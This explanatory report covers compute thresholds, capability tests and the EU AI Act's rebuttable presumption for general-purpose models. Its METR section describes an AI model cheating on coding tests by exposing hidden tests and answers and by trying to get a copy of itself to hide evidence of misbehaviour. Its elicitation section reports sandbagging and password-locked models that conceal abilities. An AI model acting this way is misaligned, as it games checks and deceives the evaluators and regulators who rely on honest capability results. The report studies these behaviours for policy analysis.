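# Rebuttable presumptions in AI regulation: combining training-compute thresholds with capability tests

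## Compute thresholds, capability tests and legal presumptions

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a given fact unless a party brings enough evidence against it. Some laws, bills and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) use this device, or something close to it, to identify models that need extra oversight. The given fact is usually the amount of computation used to train the model. If that amount is large enough, the rule-maker presumes that the model is highly capable and possibly dangerous, and the developer may respond with evidence of what the model can do, mostly test results. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the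 most advanced models.

The procedure is roundabout because a regulator has no easy way to observe dangerous capability directly. Suppose the worry is that a model could help an amateur break into computer networks. The developer can count the training compute before training ends, and the count doesn't depend on how thoroughly anyone later tests the model, but it measures capability only loosely. A test measures the capability itself. A high score is good evidence that the model has it, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks it or that the test failed to reveal it.

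### What the two signals measure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies or a presumption arises. Training compute is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP.

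Definitions of training compute differ somewhat. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data, because the known relationships between compute and performance apply to that run. The recitals of the EU AI Act also count compute used later to improve the model before release, including through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, so counting it made little difference to the total.

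The case for using compute as a signal of risk rests on scaling laws, which describe the observed tendency of models trained with more compute to make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater ability on practical tasks, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. All three relationships are loose, which is why Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Specialised models can fall outside the pattern altogether. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules and generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

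The two main kinds of capability test are benchmarks, which score a model on a standard set of questions or tasks, and red-teaming, a more open-ended search by experts for dangerous behaviour. The results of both depend on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as prompting, providing tools, allowing repeated attempts and fine-tuning. They also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. Results can understate what a model can do because testers put in too little effort (under-elicitation) or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), whether by its developer's design or on its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) asks for clarity about how much time outside testers had and how deep their access was, since readers may take the results as assurances of safety.

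A low score should reassure a regulator more if the test has a higher detection rate, which is the share of truly capable models that it would identify as capable. Suppose a regulator estimates from compute alone that a model has a 50% chance of having some dangerous capability, and that the test never flags a model that lacks it. If the detection rate is 80%, a low score reduces that chance to about 17%. If the detection rate is 40%, the chance is still about 38%. Usually nobody knows the detection rate, because that would require knowing which models are truly capable.

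### Presumptions and the two burdens

Under the Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 301 Definitions*, a presumption is a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires a court to make from another fact established in the case. Arizona, for instance, presumes that a person absent for five years is dead, so whoever relies on the presumption must prove the absence but not the death. In AI regulation, the established fact is the amount of training compute and the assumed fact is the model's capability.

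A presumption differs from an inference, which a court may draw but need not, and from a conclusive rule, under which no evidence can change the result once the threshold is crossed. The Hawaii commentary observes that conclusive presumptions resemble ordinary substantive rules because they hold whether or not the assumed fact is true. A conclusive compute threshold is similarly, in effect, a rule about compute.

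The strength of a rebuttable presumption depends on which burden it moves. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward some evidence. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence leaves the decision-maker unconvinced. Under the US federal rule for civil cases, a presumption shifts only the burden of production to the other side (Justia, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*). California's Evidence Code, in the copy on Justia, recognises both presumptions that affect the burden of producing evidence and presumptions that affect the burden of proof. It limits the first kind to cases where no public policy is at stake beyond settling the dispute.

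Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 604* describes how a presumption works when it shifts only the burden of production. The court assumes the fact until someone introduces evidence that would support a finding against it, and then weighs the evidence without regard to the presumption. This is a trial rule, and an AI regulator's procedure may well differ, but the distinction between the burdens of production and persuasion still applies. Suppose a developer offers a low score from a reasonable but modest test. If the presumption shifted only the burden of production, the score would probably be enough to remove it, and the regulator would have to prove the capability from other evidence. If the presumption also shifted the burden of persuasion, the model would stay classified as capable unless the developer convinced the regulator that the test would have found the capability if the model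 had it.

### Four ways to combine the signals

A rule-maker who has both a compute count and a test score can put them together in four basic ways.

Under a *rebuttable presumption*, a model above the compute threshold counts as capable until its developer's evidence undoes the presumption.

Under a *duty to test*, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold must run capability tests, and the results decide which further duties apply. Crossing the threshold does not itself establish anything about the model. Transformer's essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a two-stage version, in which compute determines which models are evaluated and the evaluations determine the rules for deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes closer scrutiny above a compute threshold, including model evaluations, as the main approach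 to emerge so far. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, came close to a duty to test by requiring developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to share their red-teaming results with the government.

A rule can require both high training compute and a high test score before it covers a model. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also set two conditions but used cost instead of a test score. It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million.

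Under an *either-is-enough* rule, high training compute or a high capability-test score brings a model into scope. The EU AI Act also works partly this way, because the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Suppose a developer trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a country where the threshold is 10^25, and Heron scores 30 on the official test of hacking ability, below the danger line of 50. Under the rebuttable presumption, the regulator treats Heron as dangerous from the moment it crosses the threshold, but the developer can use the score to get it released from the rules if the regulator accepts the test as thorough. Under the duty to test, the developer must run the test but has no further obligations after this score. Under the both-must-be-met rule, Heron never falls in scope. Under the either-is-enough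 rule, it is in scope whatever it scores.

If a second model, Wren, took only 10^24 FLOP to train and could score 70, only the either-is-enough rule would cover it, and only if someone tested it. Under the rebuttable presumption, Heron's developer must defend the quality of the test. Under the duty to test and the both-must-be-met rule, a weak test would serve the developer as well as a rigorous one, unless the law sets a separate standard for testing.

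### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, rated eleven candidate metrics on seven features, which helps in deciding which signal should come first. One of the metrics was effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal values mean roughly equal performance. If better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result, each operation counts for twice as much effective compute. The table below gives the ratings for three of the metrics. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, which they call a first pass.

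| Feature | Training compute | Capability tests | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | Medium |
| Outside verification | High | Medium | Medium |
| Measurable before training | Yes | No | No |

They argue that training compute is easier to measure than capability. A developer can work out compute from the model's specifications or from records of chip use, whereas test scores shift with small changes to the prompt, rival benchmarks are meant to measure the same ability, and it is very hard to show that a model lacks a capability. They are right about this comparison, but compute is harder to measure than the rating suggests. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that there is no universal agreement on how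 to measure it and that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact amount.

One argument about circumvention is that a developer who cuts training compute but keeps the same algorithms gets a less capable model, and so has not evaded anything. By contrast, a developer can lower a benchmark score while barely changing the underlying ability, or choose convenient tests. This is a strong argument against using tests as the sole trigger, but it covers only genuine reductions in compute. A company might instead change its bookkeeping, for example by claiming that it spread the computation across several models.

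The rating is least tested in practice on outside verification. Heim and Koessler raised the possibility that companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model's design or data. Checking a capability claim, by contrast, may require repeating the tests with access to the model. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on self-reported compute figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

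Effective compute accounts for algorithmic progress, but it needs a reference measure of performance. Using prediction error gives a fairly stable number that is a poor guide to real-world ability. Using a benchmark introduces all the weaknesses of benchmarks. Heim and Koessler thought the metric promising for companies' internal use but recommended against it for regulation.

Despite these advantages, they wanted compute to serve only as an initial filter. They argued that a crude proxy should trigger light, provisional requirements, such as notifying the regulator and assessing the model, while burdensome, definitive requirements should wait for a more precise measure. They compared this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, in which a fuller study begins only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. A filter must also work early, because a developer may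 need to protect a model from theft during training. They accepted precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided that the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary, and they welcomed the EU's rebuttal route for that reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) likewise kept compute for initial screening and made capability thresholds the key trigger for additional safety measures.

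*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes pausing development above a compute limit, argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot catch failures nobody has thought of. It would use tests to adjust the limit over time, while compute would determine whether an individual model may proceed. Compute is a crude proxy for risk, and it would need to be much more accurate in this role than as an initial filter, because a harmless model above the limit could not be exempted.

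The filter idea also assumed that pre-training would keep determining most of what a model can do, and that any change would be gradual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) now cites pre-training compute as a good example of a proxy going wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) still considers training-compute thresholds a useful pre-screen, but notes that the existing ones ignore inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. A developer can raise a model's performance by using more inference compute without changing its training-compute total.

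## How far compute counts and test scores can mislead

### Models above the line that have fallen behind

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024, is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but is now far behind the best models. Its training compute is easy to estimate because Meta published its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), which is 405 billion, and the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it was trained on, which is 15.6 trillion. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure and rates it as high-precision.

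Epoch also combines results from more than 42 benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*. That is slightly above the 125.8 that Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It is about 39 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167 on Epoch's September 2026 page for that model. The gap between Llama and the leading models has probably widened since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of the index in November 2026, but Epoch changed its statistical method that month, so the newer scores may not be comparable with the older ones.

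Llama is not the only such case. By mid-2025, when its list ends, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were probably below that threshold but might have reached it. The 33 include the original GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Mistral Large (1.1 × 10^25) and Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25), and few of them would count as leading models in late 2026. A rule based only on the 10^25 threshold treats them the same as a model released this month that also meets it.

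Raising the compute threshold tenfold would only postpone the problem. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 models to about 80, but the count rises quickly in all of them.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Epoch calls only nine of its 33 estimates high-precision. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and several other models whose developers published too little, it estimated training compute from benchmark scores, using a fitted curve that relates the two. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The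 developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch's figure for GPT-4. Epoch listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 anyway, because it outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much.

Compute estimates based on benchmark scores cannot show whether compute predicts capability, because they are derived from measured capability. They are also a poor check on the compute a developer reports. If a company reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a regulator suspected 1.2 × 10^25, benchmark scores could not show which figure was right.

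### Capable models below the line

If a compute threshold is too low, the developer of an outdated model can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is outdated. Rebuttal doesn't help with a capable model trained below the threshold, because the presumption never applies to it.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek provides the best public examples. Its models are "mixtures of experts", in which only a small part of the network is used for each token, so the formula above counts only the parameters active per token. The parameter and token counts in the table come from Meta and from DeepSeek's technical papers, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The last column applies the formula to these counts.

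| Model | Active parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

The estimate for V4.1-Flash assumes that every training token passes through all 16 billion parameters the model uses to generate text, but the model uses only 8 billion to process a prompt.

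About 3% more compute would take V4-Pro over the 10^25 threshold, so its legal position could depend on what gets counted. Fine-tuning counts towards the EU's total. It usually adds only about 1%, which would leave V4-Pro below the threshold, but Heim and Koessler knew of a case in 2024 where it added about 14%, which would put it above. The two smaller models are much further below the threshold.

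DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek infers from this that it trails the frontier by about three to six months. V4-Flash, trained with about a quarter of the EU's threshold amount of compute, also roughly matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when given a large thinking budget, but does worse than V4-Pro on knowledge tests and the hardest multi-step tasks.

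DeepSeek says that before post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a usable one), V4.1-Flash is comparable to V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding, with less than half the estimated compute. It attributes this to a more efficient design and better training data. It also says the finished model can match closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks.

That last claim comes from an interested party, and an outside measure counts against it. VentureBeat reported in September 2026 that V4.1-Flash scores 39 on the Intelligence Index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while that month's leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. DeepSeek also concedes a gap on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which matters if the worry is help with biological or chemical weapons. So V4.1-Flash is probably some way behind the frontier, but it is almost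 certainly much more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, which took about nine times as much compute to train. A threshold of 10^25 operations nonetheless covers Llama and misses V4.1-Flash.

Whether the rule is wrong about V4-Pro depends on the rule's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and a model that trails them by several months does not obviously meet that definition. If the concern is an absolute level of danger, a lag of a few months is little reassurance, because a model as good at hacking as the best models of last winter can do whatever harm those models could do.

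Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's newer and better model very likely took less compute than its predecessor. Ranking models by compute can therefore put them in the wrong order of capability, though this example doesn't put GPT-5 below any legal threshold.

Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found ways of training models to reason at length, which made extra post-training much more valuable. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods cut the pre-training needed for a given performance about tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI did not then apply these methods at GPT-4.5's scale because,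 Epoch thinks, it lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments.

Epoch expected the old pattern to return because post-training could grow quickly only while it was a small part of the total. Once it caught up with pre-training, further gains would again require much more compute overall. If Epoch is right, training compute will again rank the largest developers' models fairly well, though it may still miss smaller models. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference. V4-Flash's results with a large thinking budget are an example of the last technique.

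### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

These cases are part of a general trend in which developers need less and less compute to reach the same performance. Estimates of how fast the requirement falls vary widely. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had halved about every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months.

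If the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(24/h) over two years. The table shows what this means for a legislated threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP.

| Halving time | Source | Reduction after two years | Compute then needed to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^24 |
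| 14 months | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 3.3 times | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 times | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 28 times | 3.6 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, a developer two years later could match the models the legislator had in mind with about an eighth of the threshold compute. On the slowest estimate, it would need about a third. These estimates exclude gains from the reasoning methods of 2024 and after, because the studies measured earlier algorithms. A one-time tenfold saving from these methods, on top of the central estimate, would reduce the requirement to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP if the two gains multiplied in full, which they may not. Epoch also warns that its tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

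This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold over time if the rule is aimed at a fixed level of danger. A rule aimed at the most advanced models should raise its threshold instead, because the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. If the largest run took 10^26 FLOP when the legislator set a threshold of 10^25, the largest run two years later would take 1.6 × 10^27. The threshold would then equal less than a hundredth of the largest run's compute, down from a tenth. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move the threshold in either direction and concluded that the right direction was not obvious.

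Legislators also cannot write the pace of algorithmic progress into a formula as a constant. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need compute to develop and check new algorithms, so restricting compute may slow progress. By the same reasoning, abundant compute may speed it up.

### Three time horizons for one model

Tests avoid these problems because they measure what a model can do, however little compute its developer used to train it. But in 2026 two well-known evaluators produced very different numbers for the same model, and neither made an obvious mistake.

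METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR could read the model's raw written reasoning, which helps testers see how it arrived at its answers.

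Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

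METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways from the same runs:

- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours.

Each method makes a different assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as success assumes that Sol could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as failure assumes that it could not, which is wrong whenever Sol merely took a shortcut. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a model with a long time horizon. As a result, the interval for Sol's time horizon runs from less than two working days to several working years.

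METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

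If a law presumed Sol to be dangerous, OpenAI would cite the 11.3-hour figure to rebut the presumption, and could fairly say that it came from METR's standard method. By Transformer's account, that figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A regulator would cite 270 hours, or would point out that even the standard method cannot rule out 40 hours. It could add that finding and exploiting flaws in a test environment is itself a skill, and one that is very relevant to a rule about hacking.

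The outcome would probably depend on which of the burdens described earlier OpenAI had to meet. If it had only to produce some evidence, an estimate of 11.3 hours from a respected outside evaluator should be enough. If it had to persuade the regulator, METR's own statement that the figure is not robust would be a serious obstacle, and OpenAI would do better to rely on METR's overall judgement. That judgement has a weakness too, because it depends partly on scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

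### One puzzle benchmark, two harnesses

The second case, which doesn't involve cheating, comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores models by how few actions they need compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but the way its scores changed is relevant to tests that do.

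In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and reported its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

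This is close to a controlled experiment on elicitation, because the model and the games stayed the same. But the company that ran it wanted a higher score, and the headline result combines both changes, so it doesn't show the separate effect of each. OpenAI's harness also applied the 175,000 limit to tokens instead of characters, although OpenAI says the two are nearly equal for these games.

ARC Prize later made a similar comparison itself with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. It tested Astra on two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model, which for Astra meant keeping its hidden reasoning and summarising long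 conversations. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. More elicitation doesn't necessarily cost more, so a regulator can't judge how hard a tester tried from what the test cost.

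ARC Prize concluded that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels, but readers still quickly mixed them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, to results from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness alone, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large gain.

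If a law treated any model scoring above 80% as highly capable, a developer trying to stay out of scope would cite the 62.7% score, reasonably arguing that it came from the benchmark's own neutral harness. The regulator would cite the 99.9% score, arguing that customers will use the model with its maker's software. For a rule about danger, the regulator has the better case, because a person who misuses a model will not choose a harness for its neutrality.

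Developers sometimes prefer to report the higher score because it helps to sell a model. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives the 99.9% figure. A company that advertised the higher score and gave a regulator the lower one would have to explain the difference, but a company that expected to need a rebuttal could avoid publishing the higher score.

### Elicitation effort and deliberate underperformance

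The harness is only one part of elicitation. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning, can raise performance as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By that measure, a model pre-trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A tester who leaves out these improvements may therefore be testing a much weaker system than a determined user would end up with.

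Models may also do badly on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that a simple instruction could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while their scores on ordinary tests held up. They also trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so a tester without it would see what looked like a genuine low score.

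In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, also from 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied the same problem from the tester's side. They trained models to perform poorly without a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without using it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging for regulators, but testers need access to fine-tune the model and, for the easiest version of the method, someone who can demonstrate the task. Good demonstrations of a capability that few people have, such as designing a new pathogen, are hard to find and dangerous to collect.

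Both experiments used models that researchers had instructed or trained to hide something. They show that sandbagging is possible and that outsiders can sometimes undo it, but not how often a commercial model underperforms without anyone intending it. METR's evaluation of Sol gives some reason to keep investigating this. METR saw the model reason at some length about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It also said that testing before release cannot settle the question without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

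## The EU AI Act's rebuttable presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Systemic risk is a risk specific to the most capable of these models that could significantly affect the EU market, because of the model's reach or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

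Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and Article 52 sets out how the developer can contest that presumption.

Most of the practical detail comes from paragraphs 25 to 47 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so developers have to deal with them first.

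The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video, but it allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or predict the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute its training took. MegaSyn, the drug-discovery tool that researchers used to find toxic molecules, probably isn't either.

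### Notification before training

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the requirement or the developer knows that it will.

The deadline for notifying the European Commission often falls before training has begun. Developers plan large training runs and reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's total compute before starting the main pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period begins then. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in use, because later training could take a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the threshold.

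The notification must give the compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer calculated it, including any approximations. The developer can base the estimate on its hardware usage or on the model's architecture. For a language model, the architecture-based method uses a formula like the one applied to Llama above.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become responsible for it. In its FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission sets the threshold at modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute. Few companies that adapt existing models will exceed it, because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute.

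### The developer's evidence

Article 52(2) lets the developer file "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification. The developer must show that, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, the model doesn't present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot present such risks.

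The European Commission wants this argument to include benchmark results. If the model doesn't exist yet, the developer can forecast its results, for example by training smaller versions, measuring how their scores rise with compute and extrapolating. The Commission also strongly advises developers to send anything else that bears on capability, such as:

- the architecture and number of parameters,
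- the number of training examples and how the developer selected and processed them,
- the training techniques,
- the tools the model is likely to use, and
- how much text it can take into account at once.

Some of these details would help the Commission check whether a forecast is plausible. The information about tools matters for elicitation because a developer could test a model without tools and then sell it with them.

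The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is better placed to rebut the presumption than one at 3 × 10^26. This makes sense for new models, since compute is some evidence of capability, but compute is a poor guide to the capability of an old model such as Llama 3.1 405B.

The rules on the burden of proof are slightly inconsistent. The Commission's guidelines give the developer the burden of "adducing evidence" that the presumption should not apply, which resembles a burden of production. But Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the developer's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. That is closer to a burden of persuasion, because a developer that leaves the matter in doubt has not met it.

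The European Commission's guidelines add that the arguments must be "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, wording that also appears in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Calling something into question only requires raising doubt about it, but "manifestly" means the doubt must be obvious. A developer with mixed evidence would probably fail to rebut the presumption. For example, METR's conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol raise doubt about the model's abilities but don't make it obvious that they fall short of those of the most advanced models.

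The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, so a developer whose rebuttal failed could argue in court that the Commission had required more than the Act does. The Commission could reply that the Act allows rebuttal only "exceptionally".

### The decision and its effects

The Commission must hear the developer before rejecting its arguments. The developer receives a draft of the decision and can see the file, except for confidential material and business secrets. The final decision must give reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it.

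The Commission has to compare the developer's model with the most advanced ones, which mostly belong to competitors. If it relies on those companies' confidential test results, the exception for business secrets may prevent the developer from checking how the results were obtained.

A developer that files arguments against the presumption must still comply while the Commission considers them, even if its model is weak despite being above the threshold. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, with no retroactive effect.

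Acceptance is also provisional. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can still designate the model later on other grounds.

Renotification gives the Commission some protection against under-elicitation. The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after pre-training as part of that model's lifecycle, so a major round of further training could require a new notification. A new harness that greatly raised the model's scores probably could too, since it would show that the original test results were incomplete. But the Commission would usually depend on the developer to report the improvement, and the developer would have a strong reason to call it minor.

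### Why planned safeguards do not count

A developer can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities. The European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, as a reason to exempt a model. In its view, the model still poses the risks, and the developer must keep assessing and reducing them. The developer can count the safeguards towards its duty to reduce risk under Article 55.

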